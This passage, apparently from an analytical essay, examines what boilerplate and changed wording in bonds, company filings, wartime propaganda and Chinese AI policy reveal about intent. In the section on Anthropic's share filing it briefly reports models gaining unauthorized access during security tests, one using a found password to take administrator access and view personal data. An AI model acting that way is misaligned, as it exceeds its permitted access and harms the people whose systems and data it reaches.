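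The lawyers had several reasons for leaving the clause alone. Investors like standard bonds, and nobody wanted to be the first to test their reaction to a different one. A higher court might correct the mistake. A state that changed the clause in new bonds would cast doubt on its old ones, because a holdout could argue that the old wording must have meant something else. The officials and bankers working on a bond would probably have moved on before any default. Gulati and Scott put much of the blame on the economics of large law firms, which depend on a high volume of deals.

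A lawyer could have had any of these reasons and still thought the clause was bad. Anyone who took its survival as a sign that governments or their lawyers supported it would have been wrong.

### The stories lawyers told

About two dozen of the most senior lawyers were asked why the clause had not changed, and nearly all of them explained where it came from instead. In *Origin Myths, Contracts, and the Hunt for Pari Passu*, Weidemaier, Scott and Gulati (2010) checked these accounts, and one that Buchheit had published with a colleague, against more than 1,300 bond documents from 1823 to 2010. In the table, a secured loan is one for which the state has pledged particular assets or revenues.

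| Story about the clause | What the researchers found |
|---|---|
| It stopped states from reserving revenues for new lenders | Of 372 bonds from before the end of World War II, 164 pledged revenues or assets, but only 30 had the clause, usually to put particular loans on an equal footing |
| Lawyers copied it from corporate bonds by mistake around 1990 | 28 of 30 unsecured bonds from the 1960s already had it |
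| It ranked creditors in the days when navies collected debts | Bonds of Cuba, Panama and other likely targets lacked it, while some British bonds had it |
| Small banks demanded it after the debt crisis of the 1980s | It was common long before, though its wording later shifted in creditors' favor |
| It moved from secured to unsecured loans in the early 1970s (Buchheit's account) | Most early examples were in secured loans, but a few unsecured bonds had it from 1899, and most did by the 1960s |

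Buchheit's account held up best, though it had the date wrong. When the researchers told the lawyers they had found the clause in Bolivian bonds from 1871, none of those they called asked for a copy.

The stories were also wrong about the lawyers. Many confessed the "dark secret" that they copied terms without thinking, but the clause had been changing since the early 1990s. The changes often added a reference to payment, which made Elliott's reading more plausible. Some senior lawyers blamed junior staff for these changes, although junior staff had good reason to leave the template alone. In one negotiation, a junior lawyer refused to restore a line missing from his firm's form, even though part of the contract was gibberish without it.

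At least one client, a government, got a very different explanation when it asked its lawyers why its clause had the risky wording. They sent a memo noting that several highly rated borrowers used similar language, which suggested that the wording was a way of reassuring investors. Lawyers talking to professors described the clause as an accident of history rather than a choice, as the memo had presented it. Someone who had seen only one of these explanations would probably have believed it.

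### Whether a changed word shows intent

Unlike the traditional clause, Argentina's mentioned payment. Was the difference deliberate? The Second Circuit treated the difference as important, writing in 2013 that the clause's "particular language" had dictated the result. But according to Credit Slips, nearly half of the government bonds issued under foreign law in the 2000s had wording with the same effect.

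Choi, Gulati and Scott (2017), in *Variation in Boilerplate*, used the aftermath of the New York rulings as a test. They compared four versions of the clause:

- The traditional version promises equal rank.
- Argentina's version promises equal rank in payment.
- A rare version, which Italy used in 2010, promises proportional payment outright.
- The version safest for the state makes an exception for its own mandatory laws, so it could legislate its way out.

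If states had chosen their versions deliberately, we would expect those with wording like Argentina's to have rewritten it to restore the meaning they had intended, and the others to have kept theirs. If the differences were accidental, we would expect everyone to have been willing to move to a single version once somebody organized it.

The researchers examined 691 bond offerings by 90 governments between June 2011 and December 2016. Few states changed the core wording until October 2014, when lawyers and officials met to agree on a reform. The states then converged on the traditional version, which rose from 22.6% of offerings in 2011 to 69.4% in 2016. Wording like Argentina's fell from 30.2% to 8.3%, and the exception for local law fell from 47.2% to 21.5%. In twelve cases a state deleted that exception, giving up its best protection against holdouts, although the New York rulings had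 not dealt with the exception.

The researchers conclude that the variations were closer to random mutation than to design. Someone adapting an old contract to a new deal changes a few words, nobody checks because nobody attaches meaning to the clause, and the altered version becomes the next template. The researchers call such clauses contractual black holes, "emptied of any recordable meaning" (quoted in Bernstein 2017, *Black Hole Apparitions*).

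One weakness of the test is that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the US Treasury were promoting the traditional wording. The researchers reply that the IMF wanted less trouble from holdouts and would not have pushed states to give up protection. But if it mainly wanted everyone to use the same clause, its pressure could explain the pattern. Two of the researchers had organized one of the October meetings, and they acknowledge that it may have helped cause the change they were studying. The convergence is good evidence that by 2014 few governments cared enough about their version to keep it, but it doesn't rule out that the first lawyer to use the word "payment" had a reason.

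In their study with Weidemaier, Scott and Gulati had instead read the earlier changes as a sign that lawyers were paying attention. Both readings may be partly right, since a lawyer can edit a sentence carefully without knowing what it does. Such an edit is evidence that someone noticed the wording, but little evidence of the client's position. Argentina's wording was in almost half of the market's bonds, and states were ready to drop it when asked, so its likelihood ratio for a deliberate promise of equal payment was probably close to 1.

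### Copied compromises and surviving mistakes

Deliberate wording can also turn into boilerplate. *Contractual Landmines* (Scott, Choi and Gulati, 2024) collected seventeen risky departures from standard bond terms that parties had used as leverage when states ran into trouble. In a sample of 100 contracts from 2020 to 2022, they found an average of nine each. They then asked 31 leading lawyers how the departures had got there.

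Some stock phrases were compromises. In bonds, a state normally waives its immunity from lawsuits as far as the law of the place where creditors sue permits. Some contracts instead waive it "to the full extent permitted by applicable law", which could include the state's own law and so might let the state take the waiver back. One lawyer defended some uses of such phrases as concessions needed to close a deal when a government's legal officers had doubts. Investors got their waiver, and the parties put off the hard question until a dispute, which might never come. But he worried that such compromises "sometimes migrate into deals where they are not needed". A reader who has only the later contract therefore can't tell whether a phrase was negotiated for that deal or left over from an earlier one.

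The researchers relied heavily on who benefited from a clause to judge whether it was deliberate or a mistake. A 2012 Zambian bond let the government amend the terms in any way that, in its "sole opinion", did not materially harm bondholders. The researchers concluded that someone on the government's side had added this on purpose. Other bonds allowed creditors to demand early repayment if the state defaulted on any of its debts, which could include a local firefighter's disputed salary. This helped neither side in negotiations, so the researchers attributed it to carelessness.

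The lawyers resisted the idea that anyone had planted favorable wording. The most that one of them had seen was a government's lawyer not fighting hard to correct a mistake that helped the client. The researchers accept that some of the favorable terms may have begun as mistakes, so it is risky to infer intent from who benefits. If lawyers correct the errors that hurt their client and leave the ones that help, the remaining errors will look deliberate.

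### A change made for the audience

In 1997 Kazakhstan issued bonds under New York law that let holders of 75% of the debt change the payment terms for everyone. Until then such bonds had required unanimous consent, so any one holder could block a change. Hardly anyone noticed, but when Mexico did the same in February 2003, finance ministers and newspapers hailed it as a milestone in fighting financial crises, and other countries followed.

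For *Public Symbol in Private Contract* (2006), Gelpern and Gulati collected over 100 accounts from investors, lawyers, economists and officials involved in the shift to collective action clauses. Very few privately thought the clauses would do much in a crisis, and the doubters included people whose speeches and websites claimed credit for them. Their aims were to show commitment to a new way of handling crises, to win political favor or to build a reputation. Gelpern and Gulati conclude that people adopted the clauses at least partly "for what they said".

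The collective action clauses were a very clear deviation from boilerplate, since governments chose them openly and explained them at summits. A reader could have correctly inferred that those governments wanted to be seen supporting the remedy, but would have been mostly wrong to infer that they believed in it. The bondholders' new voting rule was binding whatever the governments' motives.

### From bond lawyers to policy writers

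The interviews were most useful for explaining why lawyers left the clause unchanged. An unchanged clause doesn't show why people kept it, so researchers have to ask. The lawyers were confident but mostly wrong about the clause's origins, because the events happened before their time or decades earlier. They also had reputations to protect, although a wish to look good can't easily explain why they described themselves as careless copyists. The 31 experts in the 2024 study blamed many errors on inexperienced lawyers, who had no chance to respond because the researchers interviewed only veterans of major reforms.

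Government bonds are also an unusually standardized market. *The Form Knows Best* (Chowdhury, Chudkowski and Gulati, 2025) drew on more than 170 interviews that also covered mergers and corporate loans, and found copying and market custom there too. But one London lawyer compared bonds to mass-produced chocolate bars and loans to "bespoke cakes". Glenn West, a mergers lawyer, objects that negotiators leave a poor form alone because they have to limit their comments, and because wording that one side considers bad may suit the other (quoted in Credit Slips, *The Form Knows Best (Does it Really?)*, 2025). The contracts scholar Hoffman and a co-author describe corporate loan negotiators who start from earlier deals and argue over small changes. A deviation is much more likely to be deliberate in such a market.

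Among AI documents, a negotiated contract is the closest match to a bond, since two sets of lawyers may settle on a vague phrase to get the deal done. But no investor will pay less for a safety framework or usage policy because one sentence is unusual, and the company can replace the whole text without anyone else's consent. Most of the bond lawyers' reasons for leaving a bad clause alone don't apply, so a sentence that survives several revisions of a policy should count for somewhat more than one that survives in bonds. It shouldn't count for much more, because no opposing lawyer reads a policy line by line, and a mistake may last because nobody checked.

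The collective action clauses have a closer parallel in the promises AI companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit to publish safety frameworks. A company could have joined for the reasons that governments gave Gelpern and Gulati, so its signature is weak evidence that its leaders expected the frameworks to work. Later edits to its framework may be more revealing, because a framework is more like an annual report than a bond. A single company rewrites its annual report every year, and statistics suggest that the changes carry information.

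## Statistics on company filings: repeated and changed text

Companies whose shares trade in the United States must send a long annual report, the 10-K, to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market. They send a shorter report, the 10-Q, after each of the other three quarters. The sections stay the same from year to year, and most companies start from last year's text. Researchers can therefore study how thousands of companies revise a standard document on a fixed schedule, and use profits and share prices to see how each company fared afterwards. They have no comparable data for bonds or safety frameworks.

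### Three ways to measure boilerplate

The simplest measure compares a company's report with its own report from a year earlier. Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen (2018), in *Lazy Prices*, explain it with two short sentences, "We expect demand to increase" and "We expect worldwide demand to increase". The first has five words, the second has six, and they share five. When no word occurs twice in a sentence, the score called cosine similarity is the number of shared words divided by the square roots of the two lengths:

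5 ÷ (√5 × √6) = 0.91

Identical texts score 1, and texts with no words in common score 0. "We expect weakness in sales" shares only "we" and "expect" with the first sentence, so its score is 2 ÷ (√5 × √5), or 0.40. In longer texts, the formula also accounts for how often each word occurs.

The score does not measure meaning. "We expect demand to decrease" reverses the first sentence but still scores 0.80 against it, because only one word differs. "We expect weakness in sales" conveys much the same bad news but scores 0.40. A low score means that the wording changed a lot, but someone still has to read the text to find out how.

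A second measure is the share of a report made up of sentences containing phrases that many companies use. Lang and Stice-Lawrence (2015) calculated this for annual reports from 42 countries, using four-word sequences that recur across companies. The stock phrase in the presidential orders, "consistent with applicable law", is also a four-word sequence.

Hope, Hu and Lu (2016) measured specificity instead. They used software to count the names, places, dates and figures in a company's risk warnings, then divided by the number of words. "Competition could harm our business" scores zero. The invented sentence "In March 2026 a fire at our Ohio plant cost $4 million" scores 0.25, because it has a date, a place and an amount in twelve words.

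The measures can give conflicting results for the same sentence. If a company repeats the sentence about the fire every year, it is specific but also boilerplate, in the sense that nobody has thought about it lately. A vague warning rewritten last week is new but still fits any company. Similarity is therefore the better guide to whether anyone changed the text this year, and specificity to whether the text is about this company at all.

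### What changed text predicts

Cohen and colleagues collected the 10-Ks and 10-Qs that US companies filed from 1995 to 2014 and compared each report with the same company's report for the same period a year earlier. Every month they sorted the companies into fifths by how similar the two reports were. They calculated what an investor would have earned by buying stock in the companies that had changed their text least and betting against those that had changed it most, holding each position for three months.

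After adjustment for the usual risk factors, the investor would have earned between 0.34% and 0.58% a month, depending on the similarity measure. The top of that range is about 7% a year. These figures give large companies more weight, and when every company counts equally, the range is 0.18% to 0.45% a month.

Of the changes to the text of filings, 86% were negative in tone, and the 14% that were positive predicted good returns. Companies that rewrote more later had lower profits and more bankruptcies. Legal risk is probably one reason most changes were negative, since shareholders usually sue over bad news that a company left out.

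Share prices did not react when the reports came out. Baxter International, a medical products company, had filed very similar annual reports for years. In the one it filed on February 23, 2010, it mentioned the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) 71% more often than the year before. It also changed its warning about its Colleague infusion pump from possible "additional charges" to "substantial additional charges, including significant asset impairments". Its share price stayed where it was for two months. Then the New York Times reported that the FDA was tightening its rules for such pumps and that Baxter was recalling the Colleague, and the shares lost more than 20% in about two weeks.

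Earlier researchers had noticed that prices no longer moved much when companies changed their text, and concluded that the reports had become less useful. Cohen and colleagues argue instead that investors were not comparing the two versions. Using the SEC's download records, they found that when more people had downloaded both a company's current report and the previous year's, its price moved sooner and the later effect on prices was weaker. This later effect was concentrated in the two thirds of reports that had no phrase such as "compared to last year" to point readers to a change.

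Changes to the risk factors section, where companies list what could go wrong, gave the largest result, up to 188 basis points a month, or over 22% a year. Managers rewrite their discussion of the year's results far more heavily, yet changes there gave only 11 to 22 basis points a month. This would be expected if rare changes to standing text carry more information than common ones. But 188 is the highest of several estimates, and its rough 95% range, about 55 to 320, overlaps with the range of about 26 to 90 around the overall figure of 58. The risk section may therefore not be as exceptional as it looks, and the researchers call their results by section "suggestive but not definitive".

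The data end in 2014, and traders tend to shrink a pattern like this once they know about it, so the returns may be smaller today. Smaller returns would be little evidence that changed wording has become less informative. If investors now compare the versions with software, prices should move on the day of filing, and the changes would be as informative as before.

Nelson and Pritchard (2007), cited by Cohen and colleagues, found that companies facing a greater risk of lawsuits revised their cautionary language more but did not remove it when the risk fell, so warnings accumulate. The average 10-K was about six times as long in 2014 as in 1995. A new warning may well reflect something that happened this year, but one that has stood for ten years may reflect an old lawsuit that is no longer relevant.

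### How much companies write about AI risk

AI went from rare to common in these reports within about two years. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025), in *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, searched more than 30,000 annual 10-K filings from over 7,000 companies. The share of companies that mentioned AI among their risk factors rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024. The average was still only 2.7 sentences about AI per company.

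About 26% of all companies mentioned AI as a risk but did not mention it in the section describing their business. The researchers suggest that these companies may see serious risks in AI even if it is not central to what they do. Their lawyers may instead have added a paragraph because other companies' lawyers were adding one, and a count of mentions can't show which explanation is right.

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues read the filings of 50 companies more closely and found broad boilerplate in every group, though they did not measure how much. None of the 50 mentioned dangerous AI capabilities, even though the sample included the ten largest US technology companies, among them Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta. Those three have safety frameworks about such capabilities. Leaving the danger out of their 10-Ks is poor evidence that they thought it unreal, because a 10-K only has to cover risks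 that matter to investors.

Jaworski and Sutton (2026), in *The AI Risk Observatory*, used a language model to grade how generic the wording was in passages from 9,821 annual reports by British listed companies. The lowest grade was for text that could appear unchanged in any report. The middle grade was for text that named an area of risk, such as regulation, without explaining how harm would occur or what the company was doing about it. The top grade required a description of a specific mechanism together with concrete controls, named systems or measurable targets.

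The share of reports mentioning AI risk rose from 2.8% in 2020 to 41.2% in 2025. Of those in 2025, about 11% were pure boilerplate, 78.5% got the middle grade and 10.4% got the top grade (4.3% of all reports). Most companies choose a topic but go no further, so the usual complaint that AI disclosures are boilerplate is not quite right, at least in Britain. The grades are approximate, because the line between middle and top is a matter of judgement and only one person labelled the passages used to check the model.

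Whether a company mentions AI risk also depends heavily on which rules it reports under. In 2025, 57.8% of reports from London's Main Market mentioned it, compared with 6.4% from AIM, London's market for smaller companies, which has lighter governance rules. AIM companies also have fewer people to write reports, so the rules may not be the whole explanation. Still, a missing mention often reflects the rules rather than an unworried board. Jaworski and Sutton likewise distinguish disclosing a risk from being exposed to it.

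### Whether AI talk tracks AI use

Passages about AI in company filings are now less likely to describe something the company does with it. Karasan (2026), in *The AI Disclosure Paradox*, examined 26,279 such passages from companies that had belonged to the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. A passage counted as operational only if it named an AI technology, its use and the part of the company using it, and described the use as current or the rollout as complete. A language model first classified the passages, and Karasan then corrected the totals using 1,000 passages checked by hand.

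Between 2017–2022 and 2023–2025, the number of AI passages per filing grew 6.3-fold, while the number of operational ones grew 3.3-fold. The operational share therefore fell from 25.76% to 13.45%. Companies reported more use of AI than before, but they added many more passages that didn't describe actual use. Most of these fell into a category that Karasan calls general or uncertain, rather than describing plans or pilot projects.

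*AI Washing* (Li, 2025) tested whether companies that talk more about AI also do more with it. It compared what executives at 721 US companies outside the technology industry told investors on quarterly conference calls with the number of AI workers each company employed, estimated from résumés. Although the study counted only statements about current investment in the company's own AI, these statements did not predict AI hiring over the next two years. Making them was associated with a short-term rise in the share price, which gives executives a motive to make them.

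Cao, Liu and colleagues found nearly the opposite in *Determinants and Information Content of Voluntary Artificial Intelligence Disclosure*. AI disclosure in annual reports was closely related to the number of AI jobs a company advertised. The difference may come partly from the type of document. Executives can speak more freely on a call than in a 10-K, where a false statement can lead to a penalty, and Li chose calls partly for that reason. The studies' different measures of AI activity may also contribute. Job advertisements are public, so a company that wants to look advanced can post them without hiring anybody, while résumés show who worked there.

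*Caught up in the AI rat race* ranks companies against their peers by the AI investment they report and, separately, by the investment they actually make. Technological pressure from peers led companies to report more than their actual rank justified, especially those with more to gain in the stock market. A company's enthusiasm for AI may therefore be better evidence about its competitors than about its own plans.

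### Anthropic's share filing

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic published the filing required before a company first sells shares to the public. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, reports that 93 of its 335 pages cover risk factors. In SpaceX's filing, 38 of more than 250 pages did. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counts 69,800 words of risk factors, compared with 15,600 in Meta's equivalent filing.

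The length is weak evidence that the company is unusually worried. Meta went public in 2012, when filings were shorter. Quantinuum, a quantum computing company, used 50,400 words, though people don't expect its technology to end the world. Companies also have legal reasons to add warnings, whatever their managers think.

The individual statements are more useful, and the table below sorts some that reporters picked out. The second column is a judgement, not a count. An issuer is a company selling shares.

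| Statement in Anthropic's filing | Who would make it |
|---|---|
| The company may fail to keep key staff | Almost any issuer |
| Shareholders may find it hard to replace directors | Issuers whose founders keep control |
| The company may not get enough computing power to train competitive models | Most AI developers |
| A serious incident at any AI developer could bring a backlash against all of them | Most AI developers |
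| AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" | Very few issuers so far |
| Its models do a growing part of its safety research, and models with the wrong goals could undermine it | Very few issuers so far |
| It previously underestimated how much computing power it would need | Anthropic, about its own past |
| Four of its models gained unauthorized access to outside systems during security tests | Anthropic, about its own past |

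The warning about humanity attracted most of the attention. Mills calls Anthropic the first company in modern times to go this far. The warning would be strong evidence of an unusual outlook to a reader who had never heard of Anthropic, but most readers had. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that chief executive Dario Amodei had publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. The company's lawyers could hardly leave out a danger he had publicly quantified. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* had even drafted mock extinction warnings before the real ones appeared. Given Amodei's public statements, the warning was nearly certain to appear whether or not the rest of the leadership agreed, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1 for a reader who knows about them.

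If other AI companies copy the sentence, newcomers will soon learn nothing from it either. The title of Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* suggests that they might copy it.

The four security incidents are better evidence, though of events more than of beliefs. In one, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then changed system settings and looked at someone's personal information. An outsider can in principle check an account like this, and a false one would be dangerous for Anthropic. Such accounts are also rare. In the whole British collection, Jaworski and Sutton confirmed only four reports that described harm AI had already caused. This doesn't show that Anthropic is unusually candid, because the ruling against Alphabet gave Anthropic's lawyers good reason to insist on disclosing what had already happened.

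In the commentary *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the filing mentions existential risk "briefly only in the passive voice" and concludes that Anthropic is playing the danger down to look like a normal company. Mowshowitz also calls such filings "mostly repetitious boilerplate", which weakens the inference from style. Lawyers write risk factors impersonally whatever the subject, so the passive voice by itself is to be expected whether or not a company is playing the danger down.

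Comparing how one company describes a danger to investors with how it describes the same danger elsewhere could better support Mowshowitz's conclusion, because the author and subject stay the same. Nolan reports that Anthropic's filing says the concern about humanity exists "within our organization", which is not the same as saying that Anthropic itself holds it. Amodei has been much blunter. The comparison still has to allow for lawyers' influence on the filing's wording. Since this was Anthropic's first such filing, there is no earlier text to compare it with, but if "within our organization" disappears from a later annual report, that change will be worth asking about.

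### Text drafted with language models

All three measures of boilerplate rely on rewriting taking effort, and a language model removes most of that effort. Staff can ask one to reword a whole section, which lowers the similarity score even though nobody has reconsidered anything. They can also have it add names and figures, which raises specificity. The PrivacyBee policies were easy to recognize as copies because they shared an identical paragraph. A language model can turn the same instruction into a hundred differently worded paragraphs, which would look like independent drafting to anyone searching for shared four-word sequences.

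Companies also know that investors now read with the same tools. According to *Voluntary Disclosure, Misinformation, and AI Information Processing*, companies whose readers relied more on AI cut back their voluntary disclosures after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The paper's explanation is that AI tools sometimes make things up, which makes readers warier of small disclosures and makes deliberate omissions easier to hide among the errors. If this explanation is right, companies now leave out more statements for a reason unrelated to their subject, and analysts should infer somewhat less from an omission than they could before 2022.

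Wording is still useful evidence despite both points. A language model that freely rewords a document will rarely invent a recall or a break-in, and a company that let it do so would be in serious trouble. Drafting with language models mainly weakens inferences from phrasing, such as a changed adjective or a softer verb, and should weaken inferences from checkable facts less.

### From thousands of companies to one clause

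The results in *Lazy Prices* are averages over very large groups, so they are much weaker evidence about a single case. Suppose a reader compares one company that rewrote its report heavily with one that hardly changed it, and each share's monthly return typically varies by about ten percentage points, roughly along a bell curve, for reasons specific to that company. With an average difference of 58 basis points, the shares of the company that rewrote its report would do worse in a given month about 52% of the time. With a difference of 188 basis points, they would do worse about 55% of the time. An investor with hundreds of stocks can make money from those odds, but a reader learns very little from whether a single document was rewritten.

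The scores also apply to whole documents or sections. The average 10-K in the study has 44,430 words. Baxter's revised warning about its pump added five, which would be about one word in nine thousand in a report of that length. A change that small would not noticeably affect any similarity score. Baxter's report stood out because much else had changed as well, and the researchers found the revised warning by reading the report. A company that reorganizes its report or changes law firms can also get a very low score even if the report contains no news.

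The studies of changed text test it against later profits, share prices and bankruptcies, not against the company's views. Baxter's edit was a good sign of coming trouble with the pump, but it doesn't show what Baxter's managers thought of the FDA. Readers of a revised safety framework usually want to know what the company believes or intends, and there is no measure like a share price to check that against.

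Annual reports are also informative because a company whose prospects get worse has to change the text or risk a lawsuit. AI policies mostly lack this legal pressure, so a usage policy can stay the same while the practices behind it change. Safety frameworks fall in between because SB 53 requires large developers to explain material changes. Outsiders can examine that explanation, though the company writes it.

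## Checking past inferences from official phrasing

Someone who infers a company's intentions from its safety framework rarely finds out whether the inference was right, but some wartime analysts did. During the Second World War, a team at the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) studied German broadcasts and press reports to infer what the Nazi leadership was planning. Alexander George, a political scientist at the research institute RAND, later checked the team's inferences against German files that became available after Germany's defeat. *Prediction of Political Action by Means of Propaganda Analysis* (George, 1955) introduced the project, and his book *Propaganda Analysis* followed in 1959.

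### Marking the wartime analysts' work

In February 1941, the FCC received money to monitor foreign radio. According to Mercado's *FBIS Against the Axis, 1941-1945*, many of the agency's analysts were academics. One of them, Hans Speier, had emigrated from Germany and been studying German war propaganda in New York.

George's *Propaganda Analysis* contains twenty case studies, according to the CIA's review of the book. In each, George reconstructed how the analysts had reasoned and compared their conclusions with German war documents and other records. The analysts had tried to infer, for example, whether Germany would launch an offensive in Russia in 1943 and what it expected in 1942 about an Allied second front. George could score only the inferences that the records could confirm or refute. The results were good enough for George to conclude, cautiously, that propaganda analysis could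 be a diagnostic tool for certain kinds of inference.

In the 1956 journal version of the paper, George also tried to explain why the successful inferences had worked. The analysts had reasoned backward from a broadcast to the propaganda strategy that would produce it, then to the expectations or intentions that must have led the leaders to adopt that strategy, and then to the situation that would explain those expectations or intentions. At each step, something else might have led to the same words, so the analysts also had to consider the alternatives.

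British analysts doing similar work applied this kind of reasoning to Germany's secret V-weapons. In 1943 German propaganda was promising retaliation against Britain. The analysts assumed that the propagandists would not deliberately deceive their own people about an increase in German power, so they concluded that some sort of new weapon existed. They also reasoned that Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, would avoid promising retaliation too long before it could happen. They put the limit at about three months and used it, together with subtle shifts in the propaganda, to estimate when German leaders expected the weapon to be ready.

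The first flying bombs did not hit London until June 1944. The late launch doesn't make the reading of Goebbels wrong, because the analysts were estimating what the leaders expected, and leaders can be wrong about how soon their engineers will finish. Only private records can show what the leaders expected. The CIA review calls the British work brilliant and says the Americans did not do as well on the same problem.

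The Americans also missed signs of German concern about North Africa, where the Allies landed in November 1942. Nobody had briefed them to look for such signs, so they kept searching the broadcasts for worries about an invasion across the English Channel or in northern Europe. People who read AI policies for one particular danger can easily miss signs of others in the same way.

George's test has several weaknesses. The score left out inferences that the records could neither confirm nor refute, and these may well have been the vaguer ones. George did the matching after the war, knowing how events had turned out. The analysts also followed the war news, so some of their correct inferences might have come from the news rather than the broadcasts. A fairer test would have compared them with equally well-informed people who had not studied the broadcasts. An outside study by RAND later recommended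 keeping propaganda analysts apart from political analysts, so that their conclusions would count as independent evidence.

The method also depended on knowing the speaker. The V-weapon inference required a propaganda minister who planned months ahead and worried about broken promises. Few AI companies control their wording that tightly, and a usage policy paragraph that came from a template may have no strategy behind it.

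### Missing phrases and altered formulas

The FCC's monitoring service issued its first analytic report on December 6, 1941, the day before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. The report described Japanese radio as increasingly hostile and noted that "Radio Tokyo makes no peace appeals", although the station had made them during earlier periods of tension.

The absence of appeals was evidence because they had been usual, just as a missing clause is evidence when a document would normally have it. But the report gave no date or target, and relations were already so bad that a well-informed newspaper reader might have expected war. Mercado tells the story in the CIA's own journal as one of the service's successes. To judge the method, we would also need to know how often the appeals were absent and no attack followed.

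Governments that control their official language closely should be easier to read this way. The Soviet Union had fixed formulas for many political subjects, and China still does. Chinese officials call such a formula a *tifa*, and the Communist Party tells officials and editors which ones to use. Repetition of a formula therefore mostly shows that people are following instructions, but when a formula changes or disappears, someone with authority has probably approved the change. In government bonds, by contrast, an altered word could spread through the market without anyone deciding that it should.

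The method had a notable success in the Korean War. According to *Propanal* (Terrazas, 2021), a US Army thesis on the history of propaganda analysis, other intelligence organizations counted 18,000 Chinese "volunteers" in Korea in November 1950. The radio analysts estimated at least 100,000, and possibly many times more, solely because China's propaganda campaign was so unusual. Terrazas calls their estimates fairly accurate, but they gave a minimum, which is easier to get right than an exact number.

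Some other reported successes are much weaker evidence. Internal reviewers concluded that propaganda analysis would have predicted the Soviet bloc's break with Tito, Yugoslavia's leader, possibly several weeks ahead, and perhaps the Berlin blockade too. But they already knew what had happened, and that makes it easy to pick out the one altered phrase that mattered.

The CIA's Office of Current Intelligence wanted propaganda analysts to report only on the content and direction of the propaganda, and called any conclusion beyond that "dangerous" and "hazardous". That rule would have prevented the good estimate of Chinese troops along with any bad ones. The analysts were cautious too, at least during the Second World War, when they resisted making regular predictions because they worried that officials would rely on them too much.

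### How China warns before using force

*China's Forbearance Has Limits* (Godwin and Miller, 2013) examines how China has threatened its opponents since 1949. In a typical dispute, China begins by protesting. If the dispute continues, it hints at force and later mentions it openly. It also insists that nobody should mistake its restraint for weakness.

The rank of the speaker also rises. A remark by a foreign ministry spokesman carries less weight than a formal statement by the ministry, which carries less than a statement in the name of the government. In *People's Daily*, the party's newspaper, a "commentator article" ranks below an editorial, which ranks below the very rare "editorial department article". A reader who didn't know these rankings could easily take an angry commentator article as a sign that the government was about to act.

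American officials use a similar scale. Godwin and Miller place "no option has been taken off the table" one step below "all options are on the table". The two phrases have nearly the same literal meaning, but the second is the stronger threat because officials normally use the first one before it.

China issued graded warnings before all four of the major conflicts in the study: its entry into the Korean War in 1950, the border war with India in 1962, the border fighting with the Soviet Union in 1969 and the invasion of Vietnam in 1979. It also issued them during the American build-up in Vietnam from 1965 to 1968 and in four disputes over Taiwan between 1991 and 2004, none of which led to war between China and its opponent. Someone who predicted war after every set of warnings would have been right in four of the nine cases.

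The study treats the warnings over Vietnam in the 1960s and Taiwan in 1991 as successful deterrence. That may be correct, since Taipei did eventually back down from the statements and actions that had angered Beijing, but a successful bluff leaves the same record as a sincere threat that worked. A warning is clearly a false alarm only if the opponent ignores it and suffers nothing. Many of China's warnings ended this way. From 1958 it issued hundreds of numbered "serious warnings" about American ships and aircraft entering areas it claimed, and the patrols continued. In the Soviet Union, "China's final warning" became a common expression for an empty threat.

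So the absence of these warnings is more useful evidence than their presence. If China nearly always warns before using major force, then the lack of a warning is a good reason to think that no large attack is coming. A warning means that a dispute is serious, but it doesn't show how the dispute will end.

The closest thing to an exception came in January 1974, when China seized part of the Paracel Islands from South Vietnam. Godwin and Miller consider it the only potential example of China preferring surprise to deterrence. Even then, China had threatened force earlier that month, but over the Spratly Islands, a different group that South Vietnamese troops had occupied. An analyst who read that threat correctly could still have been watching the Spratlys rather than the Paracels.

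### "Safe, reliable and controllable" AI

Chinese AI policy has its own stock phrase, that AI should be "safe, reliable and controllable". The table shows where it appears and gives related wording from other official texts.

| Date | Text | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | State Council's AI development plan | AI's development should be safe, reliable and controllable |
| October 2018 | President Xi Jinping, at a Politburo study session | The same three words |
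| February 2025 | National Emergency Response Plan | Lists AI security incidents with earthquakes and infectious diseases |
| April 2025 | Xi, at another Politburo study session | The same three words, with a call for monitoring, early warning and emergency response |
| September 2025 | AI Safety Governance Framework, second version | Adds "prevent loss of control" as a principle |
| October 2025, in force January 2026 | Amended Cybersecurity Law | Adds language on AI risk monitoring, assessment and security oversight |

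The formula Xi used in April 2025 was nearly eight years old and predated ChatGPT by five years. Its repetition is therefore almost no evidence that the leadership had become more worried about advanced AI.

The call for early warning and emergency response is more informative, but its vocabulary is borrowed as well. China's Emergency Response Law already divided the handling of any emergency into four phases, including "monitoring and early warning" and "response and rescue". The wording suggests that officials had decided to bring AI into the existing emergency system, but it doesn't show which kind of AI emergency they had in mind. Official guidelines on AI emergencies from September 2025 use the same four phases and take their ten categories of incident from an existing standard.

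English translations can hide another ambiguity. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". Translators rendered it as "safety" in the title of the AI Safety Governance Framework and as "security" in the title of a 2025 standard, Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. In English, the first title might suggest accidents and AI escaping human control, and the second hackers or political stability, but that contrast comes from the translation. A Chinese official can use the word without choosing between these concerns.

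In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) take this wording to show serious concern about catastrophe, meaning an AI event as destructive as a major natural disaster. They rely partly on the February 2025 emergency plan, which lists AI next to earthquakes and epidemics. This is one plausible reading, but the same list includes network data security, and its items share a need for "mass monitoring and prevention". AI's inclusion shows that someone thought it deserved attention, but doesn't show that they thought it could kill as many people as an earthquake.

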